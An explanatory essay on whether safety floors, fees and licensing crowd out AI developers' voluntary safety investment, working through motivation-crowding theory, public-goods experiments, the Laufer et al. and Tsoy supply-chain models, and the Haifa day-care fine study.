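# Whether fees or licensing reduce AI developers' voluntary safety investment

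## What counts as voluntary safety investment, and how regulation could reduce it

Voluntary safety investment is the money, staff, computing power or delay that an AI developer devotes to safety beyond what the law requires. It matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. When a government introduces a requirement or a charge, these companies may reduce their voluntary effort, which economists call crowding out. An increase in voluntary effort is called crowding in. Total safety work can grow even when voluntary effort shrinks, so crowding out alone does not make a law harmful.

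### What developers do by choice, and why

Testing before release is the most familiar voluntary safety investment. A developer pays staff and outside specialists to try to get a model to help with dangerous tasks, such as making a weapon or breaking into a network, before customers can use it. Developers also pay for safety research, such as studying a model's internal computations, and for security to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that anyone with the right hardware could copy and use to run the model. Delaying a release is also an investment, because a finished model earns nothing while it is withheld. OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for about nine months in 2019, though no law required it to.

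Safety work counts as voluntary only if it goes beyond what the law requires. If a statute starts to require a test that a developer already runs, voluntary investment falls, but the developer is doing the same work and nobody is less safe. The falls that matter are those in which a developer stops doing some of its safety work.

Developers usually have several motives for this spending. One is intrinsic motivation, the willingness to act for the sake of the act or its purpose, without outside reward or penalty. A company's founders, managers and researchers may care about safety in this way, and some of them will press for a delay that costs them money. Another motive is image, the wish to be seen, by others or oneself, as someone who cares. A third is expected profit, where hospitals and banks prefer a reliable model or an accident would bring lawsuits. Finally, a developer may hope that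 a good record will persuade legislators to leave the industry alone. Outsiders can rarely tell these motives apart. OpenAI gave the risk of misuse as its reason for holding back GPT-2, and some critics called the delay a publicity exercise.

The mix of motives matters because a new law affects each one differently. The commercial case for a reliable product stays mostly the same. Developers can no longer hope to head off the law once it passes, though they may still invest if a stricter one is in prospect. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, by Bénabou and Tirole, offers a formal theory of the image motive. In its model, people differ in altruism and greed, and they care about their reputation or self-respect. Rewards and punishments create doubt about why anyone does a good deed, so the deed earns less credit and some people stop doing it.

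Intrinsic motivation is the motive psychologists have studied most and the hardest to extend from people to companies. In their survey *Motivation Crowding Theory*, Frey and Jegen (2000) argue strongly that crowding out is real, but they find it unsurprising that no relevant effect appeared among competing firms and in workplaces. They add that crowding out might still play a part when firms or projects fail.

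### Three instruments and five routes

Governments have three main instruments here. A safety floor is the minimum level of safety that the law requires. A fee is a payment due to a public or industry body, either fixed or rising with a measure of the activity, such as the amount of compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models). A licence is permission that a developer must hold before starting an activity. It comes with conditions, and the authority can refuse or withdraw it. In practice the three overlap, since a licence usually includes a safety floor in its conditions and often carries a fee.

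Voluntary effort could fall under them by several routes:

- A floor, or a licence condition that works as one, can take up the staff and computing time that a developer had been spending on safety work of its own choosing.
- A fee can look like the price of taking a risk, and a developer that has paid may feel free to take it, much as parents came later to collect their children once day-care centres fined them for lateness.
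- A floor or a licence with close inspection can strike managers and researchers as a sign of distrust, and they may respond by doing what the conditions demand and nothing more.
- Any legal duty blurs the signal that good conduct used to send, because outsiders can no longer tell the developer that cares from the one that complies.
- A fee or a slow licensing procedure uses up money and time, which changes what a developer can afford to spend on safety while its competitors keep moving.

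Regulation could reduce voluntary safety investment by taking up staff time and money, without changing anyone's motives. Frey and Jegen draw the same line when they distinguish motivation crowding from an older use of the term in public finance, where economists say that government subsidies crowd out private donations. Those donors want the same things as before and are responding to new circumstances, whereas motivation crowding changes what people want. The difference matters to a regulator because effort that lapsed for lack of money should return when the money does, while effort that lapsed because people stopped caring may not.

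### Blood, puzzles and pollution charges

The idea that payment can drive out goodwill began with *The Gift Relationship* (1970), a book about blood donation by Richard Titmuss, a British writer on social policy. In *The Gift of Blood*, an essay taken from the book, Titmuss (1971) estimated that Americans gave about 6 million units of blood a year in the mid-1960s, excluding a fast-growing trade in plasma. About a third came from people who were paid, only 9 percent was given freely to strangers, and most of the rest was given to repay blood owed under some contract. In New York City, the paid share rose from 14 percent in 1952 to 55 percent in 1966, while the share from unpaid community volunteers fell from 20 percent in 1956 to about 1 percent in 1966. He concluded, in a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, that the trade in blood "represses the expression of altruism".

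Titmuss also thought the bought blood was worse. A study at the National Institutes of Health followed 68 heart-surgery patients and found hepatitis in 53 percent of those whose blood came almost entirely from paid donors, and in none of those whose blood came almost entirely from volunteers. The groups were small and some of the paid blood came from another part of the country, so geography may explain some of the gap. But Titmuss's explanation was plausible, because no laboratory test could yet detect the virus, so doctors had to rely on what donors told them, and a donor who badly needs the money has a reason to hide an illness.

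Titmuss also judged licensing and inspection "helpless" to control the private market in blood. One commercial blood bank in Kansas City held a federal licence although its 78-year-old medical director had no training in blood banking and a witness reported worms on the floor.

Titmuss's figures only weakly support his conclusion. He admitted to "informed guesswork" in compiling them, and falling shares do not show that anyone stopped giving because others were paid. Frey and Jegen recount that the economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow reviewed the book and saw no reason why a higher price would not bring in more blood. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997) say the debate died down quickly because it lacked both an analytical framework and convincing evidence. Decades later, *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008) tested the idea directly in a field experiment, and the results differed markedly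 between men and women.

Psychologists reached a similar idea separately. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes three experiments that Edward Deci published in 1971. In the first, 24 people assembled blocks to match drawings over three sessions. One group earned $1 for each puzzle solved, in the second session only; the other group was never told about money. During a break in the first and third sessions, the experimenter left the room and an observer secretly timed how long people kept working on the puzzles when they could have read a magazine. That time fell in both groups, but more in the paid group. In the second experiment, Deci paid one of two four-person teams of headline writers at a college newspaper 50 cents a headline for three weeks. After the payments stopped, that team hardly got any faster, while the unpaid team kept improving. In the third,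 he gave praise instead of money, and participants stayed interested in the puzzles.

The samples were tiny, and the puzzle result was only marginally significant. In the abstract of *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*, Deci claimed only that motivation "tended to decrease" when the reward was money. He measured interest after the payments had ended, and never disputed that money works while it is on offer. Most regulation stays in force for years, so the closer parallels to his experiments are a law that a later government repeals, or perhaps the safety work that a rule does not cover.

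Bruno Frey, an economist at the University of Zurich, brought the idea into economics and extended it from rewards to regulation. Frey (1992), in *Pricing and regulating affect environmental ethics*, argued that pollution charges may crowd out people's environmental ethics, even in areas where no charge applies, and that standards harm those ethics less than prices do. If that is right, a fee on compute would reduce goodwill more than a safety floor would. Frey (1993), in *Shirking or work morale?*, argued that workers, who often put in more effort than they have to, withdraw this "excess morale" when an employer assumes they have less of it than they do. Frey (1997), in *From the Price to the Crowding Effect*, presented a general theory of crowding that covered both higher prices and stricter regulation. One of his cases was a planned nuclear waste store in Switzerland, where support dropped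 sharply after residents were offered compensation.

Frey and Jegen put the theory into a short piece of mathematics. A person chooses the level of performance P at which the benefit B of doing slightly more equals the extra cost C. An outside intervention E then shifts the chosen level P* by

dP*/dE = (B_PE − C_PE) / (C_PP − B_PP)

The denominator is positive, because each further increase in performance adds less benefit and more cost, so the sign of the numerator determines whether the intervention raises or lowers performance. C_PE is the intervention's effect on the cost of doing slightly more. Sanctions for low performance make it negative, which raises performance. B_PE is the intervention's effect on the benefit a person gets from doing slightly more. Standard economics assumes it is zero. Frey and Jegen expect it to be negative when people feel controlled, which lowers performance,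 and positive when they feel supported, in which case both effects raise performance. When people feel controlled, the two effects oppose each other, and only measurement can show which is larger in a given case.

### A simple accounting rule

A cruder rule is enough to keep voluntary effort and total safety apart. Suppose a developer spent V on safety before the law, loses a share k of its motivation when the law arrives, and cuts its own spending in proportion. The law sets a floor F. The developer then ends at

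max(F, (1 − k)V)

In a hypothetical example, a careful developer spends 100 on safety before regulation and a careless one spends 30, k is 0.2 and the floor is 80. Under regulation, the careful developer's own motivation supports only 80, which equals the floor, so its spending falls to 80. The careless developer's motivation supports only 24, but the floor raises its spending to 80. Total spending rises from 130 to 160, while voluntary spending falls from 130 to zero because neither developer does more than the law requires. Of the careful developer's original 100, 80 is now compulsory and only 20 has been cut.

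A lower floor gives a different answer, and so does a fee with no floor at all.

| Illustrative case, k = 0.2 | Careful | Careless | Total | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any rule | 100 | 30 | 130 | 30 | 100 |
| Floor of 80 | 80 | 80 | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| Floor of 40 | 80 | 40 | 120 | 40 | 80 |
| Fee, no floor | 80 | 24 | 104 | 24 | 80 |

With these numbers, the total breaks even at a floor of 50. Below that, the careless developer's spending rises by less than the careful one's falls. If the floor is at least the developers' previous average spending, here 65, the total cannot fall whatever the value of k, because every developer ends at or above that average. The fee gives the lowest total because nothing holds spending up once motivation drops. The fee row leaves out what the receiving body does with the money and any effect of the fee on how much compute developers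 buy, and either could change the result.

The rule also assumes that the authority enforces the floor. The Kansas City blood bank had a licence, but in practice its floor was close to zero. The rule's most doubtful assumption is that a unit of compulsory safety work is worth as much as a unit of voluntary work. Titmuss complained that a pint of bought blood was not as good as a pint of donated blood. Similarly, if a developer used to spend 100 on hard tests and now meets its floor of 80 with paperwork, the loss is much bigger than 20.

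### When the total is the wrong thing to count

Adding up budgets makes sense if a unit of spending removes about the same amount of risk wherever it is spent. For some dangers, it doesn't. One careless developer could cause a disaster alone by releasing a model that helps a stranger make a pathogen, and a careful developer's tests would do nothing about that model. What matters then is the lowest level of safety in the industry, which economists call a weakest-link problem. In such cases even the floor of 40 looks worthwhile, because it raises the lowest level from 30 to 40, though it cuts the total from 130 to 120. Security is also partly a weakest-link problem, because when several developers hold models of similar power, a thief needs to steal only the worst-guarded one.

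Research is closer to the opposite case, a best-shot problem, in which the highest level matters because everyone can use the best result. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect deception in a model and publishes it, its competitors can adopt the method without funding the research. Every intervention in the table lowers the highest level from 100 to 80, including the floor, which performs so well on the total. A legislature could try to prevent that loss of 20 by requiring research too, but it would have to specify in advance work that is valuable because nobody has thought of it yet.

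## Required safety work that replaces voluntary work

A law that requires someone to do part of the safety work can lead a developer to do less voluntarily, even if the developer cares about safety as much as before. In economists' basic theory of charitable giving, compulsory contributions displace voluntary ones and the total stays the same. In a recent model of the AI supply chain, a weak rule on one firm can lead another to cut back so much that the final product is less safe than it would have been with no rule.

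### Why a forced contribution should displace a voluntary one

A public good, such as clean air or published safety research, benefits people whether or not they helped to pay for it. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, showed that moving money between people who all contribute to a public good does not change how much of it they provide in total. The same reasoning applies to a tax that the government spends on the good.

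Suppose three developers each spend 10 on safety research that all of them can use. A new law makes each pay 4 to an institute that does the same research. If each developer cuts its own research spending to 6, it has as much money left as before, and total research spending is still 30. Before the law, each developer preferred this combination of remaining money and total research to the others it could have chosen. It still faces the same choice, so it picks the same combination again.

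A little algebra shows why. A developer with income w takes the contributions of the others, H, as given and chooses the total G. It keeps

w + H − G

for itself. The tax takes t from its income. Once the others have cut their voluntary contributions by t each, the money that reaches the public good without this developer's choosing is H + t. The sum w + H has not moved, and neither has the G that the developer prefers.

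*On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) shows that this result holds only if the tax takes no more from each person than that person was already giving. If a fourth developer that spent nothing on shared research must also pay 4, it has no voluntary contribution to cut. The three careful developers will trim their own spending a little further because they now get some research for free, but not by enough to cancel the whole 4, so total spending rises.

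In the theory, as in the simple accounting rule, a unit of required work counts the same as a unit of voluntary work. This assumption is more plausible for money paid into a common fund than for required tests that take staff away from open-ended research.

People often give for reasons other than increasing the total amount given. In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990), the economist James Andreoni proposed that givers also enjoy the act of giving, a feeling he called warm glow. Paying a tax produces little or none of this feeling, so people cut their voluntary giving by less than they pay in tax. A developer may behave similarly for more practical reasons. Its own safety research attracts staff, earns it a reputation and produces knowledge it can use in its products, while a payment to an institute does none of these things.

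### Experiments with compulsory contributions

Andreoni tested the prediction in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (1993). Participants played in groups of three, and each had seven tokens to divide between a private return and a public good. Andreoni chose the payoffs so that self-interested players would each contribute three tokens. In a second condition, he first moved two of each player's tokens into the public good, so complete crowding out would have cut each player's voluntary contribution from three tokens to one.

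Crowding out was 71.5 percent, meaning that for every two tokens players were required to contribute, they voluntarily gave about 1.4 fewer. The average total contribution therefore rose by about 0.6 tokens.

Taking two tokens from a player is the same as forbidding any contribution below two, so the experiment also tests a safety floor. One explanation for the higher total is warm glow, and another is that a floor raises the contribution of anyone who would have given nothing or one token, as it would for a careless developer. A third explanation is statistical. When the self-interested choice is one token and the minimum is zero, a confused player is much more likely to give too much than too little.

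Chan, Godby, Mestelman and Muller (2002) addressed that last problem in *Crowding-Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods*. They used two sizes of compulsory contribution, gave players a wider range of choices and accounted for the limits of that range in their analysis. They could not reject complete crowding out in two of three comparisons. They rejected it in the third, which was closest to Andreoni's design, but doubted that warm glow adequately explained the result.

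Crowding out also depends on whether people notice that their money has already done some good. In *An Experimental Test of the Crowding Out Hypothesis*, Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005) had participants divide money between themselves and a charity that started with either a small or a larger sum. The larger sum hardly reduced giving when participants learned only the starting amounts, but crowding out was close to complete when they learned that it came from a tax on their own income. Companies track their compliance costs, so they are probably closer to the participants who knew about the tax.

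A required minimum can also raise contributions. In *Mandatory Minimum Contributions, Heterogeneous Endowments and Voluntary Public-Good Provision*, Keser, Markstädter and Schmidt (2017) gave players unequal endowments and compared several kinds of minimum. Group contributions were highest when richer players were required to give a larger share, and these players seem to have taken the minimum as guidance on how much they ought to give. A minimum safety requirement that is higher for the largest developers would be structured the same way.

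These were games for small sums, and none of the participants had competitors or shareholders. Still, theory and experiment agree that when contributors share a public good and choose at the same time, a required minimum may raise the total by less than the amount required, but does not reduce it. Unless motives change, for example through the resentment that a rule implying distrust can cause, the total would fall only if the firms' relationship differed from this one.

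### A weak floor in the AI supply chain

An upstream developer often builds a general-purpose AI model that a downstream developer, a separate company, adapts for a hospital or a law firm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, mathematically models what happens when the law sets a minimum safety level for one or both developers. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer compares the problem to a food safety rule that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers. The suppliers can relax their own checks because they know every restaurant has to inspect the ingredients anyway.

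The simplest version has a single measure of safety and runs in this order:

1. The regulator announces a floor for the upstream developer, the downstream developer or both.
2. The two companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The upstream developer raises the model's safety from zero to a level u.
4. The downstream developer raises it further, to a final level s.
5. Customers pay for the product, and the companies divide the money.

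Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. Otherwise their payoffs are

upstream: a·r·s − c·u²

downstream: (1 − a)·r·s − d·(s − u)²

Here r is what customers pay for each unit of safety, a is the upstream developer's share of the revenue, and c and d set the costs. Costs rise with the square of the effort, so each further unit of safety costs more than the one before. Both companies invest in safety only because a safer product sells for more.

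If r, c and d all equal 1 and the two companies split the revenue equally, the downstream developer earns 0.5 for each extra unit of safety. It adds safety until the marginal cost reaches 0.5, which happens at 0.25 units, regardless of how much safety the upstream developer has provided. The upstream developer makes the same calculation and also adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.50, and each company receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

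Now the law requires the downstream developer to ensure a final safety level of 0.49. The product already exceeds this level, but the requirement changes what happens if the upstream developer does no safety work. Before the law, the downstream developer would have added its usual 0.25, so final safety would have dropped to 0.25 and revenue would have halved. Under the law, it must provide the whole 0.49 or leave the market. Providing it costs 0.2401 and brings in 0.245, so the downstream developer stays, with almost no profit. The upstream developer also receives 0.245 but has no costs. It gives up 0.005 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in safety work.

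Final safety has fallen from 0.50 to 0.49, although the combined cost of safety work has nearly doubled, from 0.125 to 0.240. The cost has risen because one company now does all the work, including the expensive last units that the two companies used to avoid by sharing it. A regulator that judged this law by industry spending on safety would wrongly conclude that it had succeeded.

Applying the same formulas to other floors, again with the revenue split equally, gives these results:

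| Floor | Upstream effort | Final safety | Upstream payoff | Downstream payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Downstream 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Downstream 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Downstream 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Downstream 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Upstream 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Upstream 0.50 and downstream 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

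A very low floor changes nothing, because the upstream developer would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall that far. Floors between 0.375 and 0.50 make the final product less safe, with the largest drop, almost a quarter, just above 0.375. Floors above 0.50 require the final product to be safer than before, even if the upstream developer contributes less.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some safety floor will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a part of it. When the floor is slightly below the unregulated level, the upstream developer loses very little revenue by letting safety fall to the floor and saves substantially on its own safety work. The range of harmful floors is wider when the upstream developer takes more of the revenue. With an upstream share of 10 percent, only floors between 0.475 and 0.50 do harm.

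### When the companies can renegotiate

A fixed equal split doesn't account for the possibility that the downstream developer might refuse to do all the work for half the money. Laufer and colleagues address this in an appendix, where the companies choose the split that maximises their combined profit once they know the law. With a downstream floor of 0.49, the upstream share rises to almost 88 percent, and the upstream developer contributes 0.245 to a final safety level that is again 0.49. The upstream payoff is about 0.370, and the downstream developer earns nothing.

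The upstream developer keeps doing safety work because it ends up with a larger share of the money. That leaves the downstream developer earning so little per unit of safety that it would reject a model that needed a lot of extra work, so the upstream developer has to supply about half of the required safety to keep its customer.

So the floor still backfires, but upstream effort falls by 2 percent instead of disappearing. Bargaining also stops many of the lower floors from backfiring. If the companies choose the split that maximises joint profit, then by the formulas the harmful range starts at about 0.44 instead of 0.375, and the largest possible loss of safety is about 0.06 instead of 0.125. In a revised version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues rightly conclude that bargaining is not enough to prevent backfiring, though in this example it roughly halves the largest possible loss.

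The revised version also gives both companies a choice between safety and performance. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 such games on a grid of floors and revenue shares, and found that some floors backfired under each of three bargaining rules. Floors on both companies can also backfire. In the simple example with equal shares, an upstream floor of 0.10 and a downstream floor of 0.49 still let the upstream developer cut its effort from 0.25 to 0.10, and final safety falls to 0.49. A floor on the upstream developer alone never backfires in their model.

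A regulator could avoid the harmful range by setting the downstream floor above the level of safety the market already delivers. This is harder when a single floor covers several industries. In one example in the original paper, Laufer and colleagues impose the same floor on three downstream markets that share an upstream developer but differ in their costs and in what their customers want. Safety falls in two of the markets, and total safety across the three also falls. A floor that is demanding for a grammar checker may be weak for medical software, and the upstream developer builds one model for both. A floor that was once strict can also end up in the harmful range if ordinary practice improves for a few years while the legal minimum stays the same.

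### Regulation as a commitment device

The last row of the table shows that the opposite can happen. With floors of 0.50 upstream and 1.00 downstream, final safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, compared with 0.1875 without any rule.

Each company paid the full cost of its own safety work but received only half of the revenue that work brought in, so each invested less than would have maximized their combined profit. If they had acted as a single company, they would have chosen an upstream level of 0.50 and a final level of 1.00, which are exactly the two floors.

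They could promise each other to do this, but the promise would not last. Once the upstream developer has invested 0.50, the downstream developer does best by adding only its usual 0.25, for a total of 0.75. As the row with only an upstream floor shows, the downstream payoff then rises to 0.313 and the upstream payoff falls to 0.125, less than the upstream developer earned with no rule. An upstream developer that expects this will not invest 0.50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides prefer the agreement to what they have, but each does better by breaking it. The law acts as a commitment device by making each company's promise credible to the other.

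Laufer and colleagues show that the same holds for any split in which both companies receive something. Floors slightly above the unregulated levels make both better off if the final level rises twice as far as the upstream one. They suggest that this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation. In the example, the two companies would gain 0.125 in total and should be willing to pay up to that amount for the law.

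But the table is also a reason to check whom the requested rule would bind. The upstream developer earns 0.25 when floors of 0.50 and 1.00 apply to both companies, and 0.414 when only the downstream floor of 1.00 applies, so it would rather have the law bind only its customers. It then contributes just enough, 0.29, to stop them from leaving, and takes all the profit. An upstream developer that lobbies for strict rules on the use of AI and light rules on its development may sincerely want safer products, but it also profits most from those rules.

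If the two companies could write safety levels into their contract and a court could check them, they would not need a regulator to bind them. Laufer and colleagues describe regulation as a kind of contract, richer than a plain revenue split, and leave other kinds of contract for later work. The commitment argument for a legal floor is therefore strongest where safety is hard for a customer to verify but easier for a public inspector.

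### A model in which the weak floor does nothing

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) finds no backfire. It also models an upstream developer, but here several downstream companies buy access to the developer's AI and compete for customers. The downstream companies, not the developer, bear the cost of accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The developer invests in safety first and then bargains with each company over an access fee. The downstream companies add their own safety work and decide how much to produce.

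Each downstream company has a target, which depends on what accidents cost it and what safety work costs. It fills whatever gap the upstream developer has left:

downstream effort = max(0, target − upstream contribution)

If the target is 100 and the upstream contribution is worth 60, the downstream company adds 40. If the upstream contribution dropped to 50, the company would add 50 to protect its own profits, without any law requiring it.

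This is why a weak floor has no effect. A legal minimum of 90 doesn't change what the upstream developer expects, because its customers would have gone to 100 anyway. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, by contrast, the downstream developer adds a fixed amount to whatever it receives, so poor upstream work makes the product less safe. The upstream developer keeps working on safety to avoid that loss. A floor removes this incentive by forcing the downstream developer to fill a gap it would otherwise have left.

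Tsoy attributes the different result to the earlier model's simple quadratic costs and to its not modelling downstream competition and bargaining directly. The costs seem to matter most. The first version of the earlier model includes bargaining over the revenue share, and the weak floor still backfires. Competition in Tsoy's model changes each company's safety target but not its willingness to fill the gap. The backfire disappears in Tsoy's model because downstream companies compare each extra unit of safety with the total they already have. In the earlier model, a downstream developer's costs start again from zero however good the upstream work was, and customers pay as much for the tenth unit of safety as for the first.

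With a floor above the target, say 120, the downstream company in the example has to add 60 instead of 40. The upstream developer still contributes 60, because the companies set the access fee after it has done its safety work. The fee depends on how much the model is worth to the buyer, and a model that needs more safety work is worth less, so passing work down to customers would lower the fee. In the earlier model, the companies fix the revenue split in advance, so the downstream developer bears the whole cost of any gap.

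The two models also give different results for rules on upstream developers. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an upstream floor of 0.50 raises final safety from 0.50 to 0.75, because the downstream developer keeps adding its 0.25. In Tsoy's model, if the law raised the upstream contribution from 60 to 80, the downstream company would cut its own work from 40 to 20. Final safety stays at the target of 100 until the upstream contribution alone exceeds it. As in the public-goods result, required work replaces voluntary work unit for unit.

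Such a rule can still be worthwhile because the upstream developer does its safety work once and every customer benefits, whereas each downstream company would have to do its own. Tsoy finds that the upstream developer tends to invest less than would be best for the industry, because the fees it negotiates do not fully reward that investment. A moderate minimum requirement on the upstream developer raises the industry's profits as long as downstream companies are still doing some safety work of their own. The commitment argument therefore still holds in his model, although the immediate gain in this case is cheaper safety rather than more safety.

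Tsoy calculates that if a regulator shifts part of the companies' existing liability for accidents to the upstream developer, fees rise to compensate and safety investment stays the same. Adding new liability usually increases investment, but can reduce it if many accidents are unavoidable, because the extra cost then shrinks the market that safety spending serves.

Both papers are purely theoretical, so which one to believe depends on how downstream companies change their safety work when the AI model they buy becomes safer. A bank that stops testing once it reaches an acceptable error rate fits Tsoy's theory. A small software company that adds the same content filter and human review to any AI model is closer to the other paper's theory. There are surely companies of both kinds. A regulator could ask companies what they do before setting a floor, and it would learn more from their answers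 than from further refinements to either theory.

Tsoy's result is also narrower than his paper's title may suggest. He assumes that downstream companies are similar, that enforcement is perfect and that the AI model improves the companies' business only modestly. He leaves out catastrophic risks and considers smaller errors that become rarer as developers add safety training.

### When customers pay little for safety

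A safety floor can backfire only if a company is making voluntary effort that it can withdraw, and in Laufer and colleagues' model, companies make that effort only because customers pay for safety. If customers pay 0.2 for each unit of safety instead of 1, and the rest of the equal-split example stays the same, unregulated safety falls from 0.50 to 0.10. Floors between 0.075 and 0.10 then reduce safety, by at most 0.025. A floor of 0.30, which had no effect in the original example, would triple the product's safety.

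Setting the floor too high is the bigger danger in such a market. A downstream floor above 0.40 would make the product unprofitable, and both companies would abandon it, whereas the limit in the original example was 2.00. Revenue from performance would reduce this danger, since customers buy AI products mainly for what they can do.

In some markets, companies make no voluntary safety effort. The revised model allows safety and performance to interfere, so that work on one makes the other more expensive. Laufer and colleagues derive a condition under which companies still invest in both. For example, if customers pay a tenth as much for safety as for performance, and the basic costs of the two are equal, companies spend nothing on safety once the interference exceeds a tenth of those basic costs. A required minimum cannot reduce safety in such a market, because safety is already at zero.

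Customers probably have little reason to pay more for frontier developers' most important tests. A law firm buying a drafting tool may pay more for accurate citations, but it has little reason to pay more for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen. Developers who run such tests voluntarily mostly do so for reasons other than customer demand.

The backfire can still happen when founders invest in safety out of conviction. In the upstream payoff, the term a·r·s can stand for money or for the value that a developer's founders place on a safe final product, and the arithmetic is the same. Founders who care only about the outcome can reasonably move their safety staff to other work once the law guarantees nearly the same outcome without them. Founders who also value doing the work themselves will cut less, as do donors who get a warm glow from giving.

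Much then depends on whether a downstream company can do the work. Laufer concedes in Fast Company Middle East that such a company "cannot easily identify vulnerabilities inherited from the base model". In the simple model, this would appear as a higher downstream cost. If d rises from 1 to 4 in the equal-split example, unregulated safety is 0.31. A downstream floor of 0.30 still lowers safety, but the upstream developer has to contribute 0.11 because its customer would leave if it did any less. Some work cannot move downstream at all. For example, a hospital software company cannot stop a thief from copying the weights on the upstream developer's servers, so a rule for hospital software gives the upstream developer no reason to spend less on guarding them.

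## Fees and fines read as a price

The companies in these models cut their safety work because a rule changes what they earn from it. A fine or a fee may also change how people see breaking a rule. A parent who picks up a child late owes the teacher an apology, unless the parent has paid for the extra half hour. If a charge makes an obligation look like a service for sale, people who used to comply out of decency may start paying to break the rule.

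### Late parents in Haifa

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports the best-known evidence, a field experiment in ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, from January to June 1998. Each centre had about 34 children and closed at four in the afternoon. If parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the children for no extra pay, though parents rarely came after half past four. The contract stated the closing time but set no penalty for missing it.

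For the first four weeks, the centres only counted late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres put up a notice saying that parents would pay 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child they collected after ten past four. The centres added the fines to the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels, and the owner kept the money. The other four centres changed nothing. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres cancelled the fine without saying why, and the counting continued for another four weeks.

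| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | First month of the fine (weeks 5–8) | Rest of the fine (weeks 9–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six fined centres | 8.0 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Four other centres | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 8.3 |

Late pickups more than doubled and stayed high after the centres removed the fine. However, most parents were punctual throughout. Assuming every child attended every day, the share of on-time pickups at the fined centres fell from about 95 percent to about 89 percent.

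Ten centres is a small sample, but the pattern is unlikely to be luck. Lateness rose at all six fined centres, and by more than at any of the other four. If the fine had made no difference, the probability that the six largest increases would all occur at the fined centres would be 1 in 210.

The fine was small compared with the 15 to 20 shekels an hour that a babysitter in Haifa earned, or the 75-shekel fine for illegal parking. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have made parents arrive on time, and they do not claim that every fine backfires.

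Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say that their data cannot show which is right. In the one based on social norms, people accept free help with restraint but buy a service as often as it suits them, and the fine led parents to treat the teacher's patience as a service. To explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity."

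The other explanation does not require parents to have moral qualms about being late. Parents start out unsure how the owner will react to frequent lateness. She might do nothing, or she might expel the child, so they are careful. An owner who responds with a small fine reveals that she is lenient and will do nothing worse. Parents then come as late as they like, and they continue after the fine ends because they still know she is lenient. This explains both the rise in lateness and its persistence with a single assumption.

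If a fine removes the shame of the conduct, the regulator should pair it with a clear statement that the conduct is wrong. If the fine reveals the regulator's weakness, the regulator should keep a more serious penalty in reserve and be willing to use it.

### Objections and later tests

The economist Ariel Rubinstein, in a passage quoted by Econlib, used the Haifa study to illustrate his complaint that behavioural economists accept intuitive and "sexy" results too uncritically. He cited a colleague's summary in which a day-care centre fined parents for each minute they were late. The fine was actually a flat sum, so a parent who arrived after ten past four paid no more for being another twenty minutes late. A per-minute fine might have affected parents quite differently.

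The record-keeping may be another weakness, because staff who must bill parents for lateness have a reason to write down cases they once overlooked, which would make lateness seem to rise. This probably does not explain the whole result, since the centres already recorded lateness before the study and the count stayed high after the billing stopped.

In *La construction d'une sanction*, Deschamps and Pénin (2014) found the opposite result in Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris that began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Late arrivals fell by about 40 percent, from an estimated 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013.

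The town designed its fine much more carefully. Parents paid for each quarter-hour they were late, from €1 for the poorest families to €10 for the richest, and the town warned that it could exclude the children of parents who kept coming late. A working group that included parents and staff had spent a year on the plan, and the town stressed in its letters the trouble lateness caused staff. Any of these features could explain why the result differed, and the study cannot separate their effects. It also had no comparison group, and only 11 of the 32 centres had complete records for 2012, with lateness rising at three of those 11.

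Online surveys that described a day-care fine also failed to reproduce the Haifa result. Respondents said they would be late less often with a fine, and they returned to their earlier answers when told it had been removed. But people are poor judges of how they would behave at pick-up time, so the surveys are weaker evidence than the behaviour of real parents.

A laboratory experiment gives the price explanation its best support. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid participants in advance to do a task. Participants who broke the contract kept the money but left a partner with extra work. One group could break the contract without paying anything, another had to pay the partner a small sum, and a third had to pay in proportion to the extra work. Average performance was the same in all three groups, but only because two reactions cancelled out.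 When participants could pay to break the contract, those who tended to care about others did less of the work and the more selfish ones did more.

In a final group, the payment went to the experimenter instead of the partner, and the considerate participants became more likely to do the task. A payment to someone else can only be a punishment, whereas a payment to the person who suffers looks like compensation and seems to settle what is owed.

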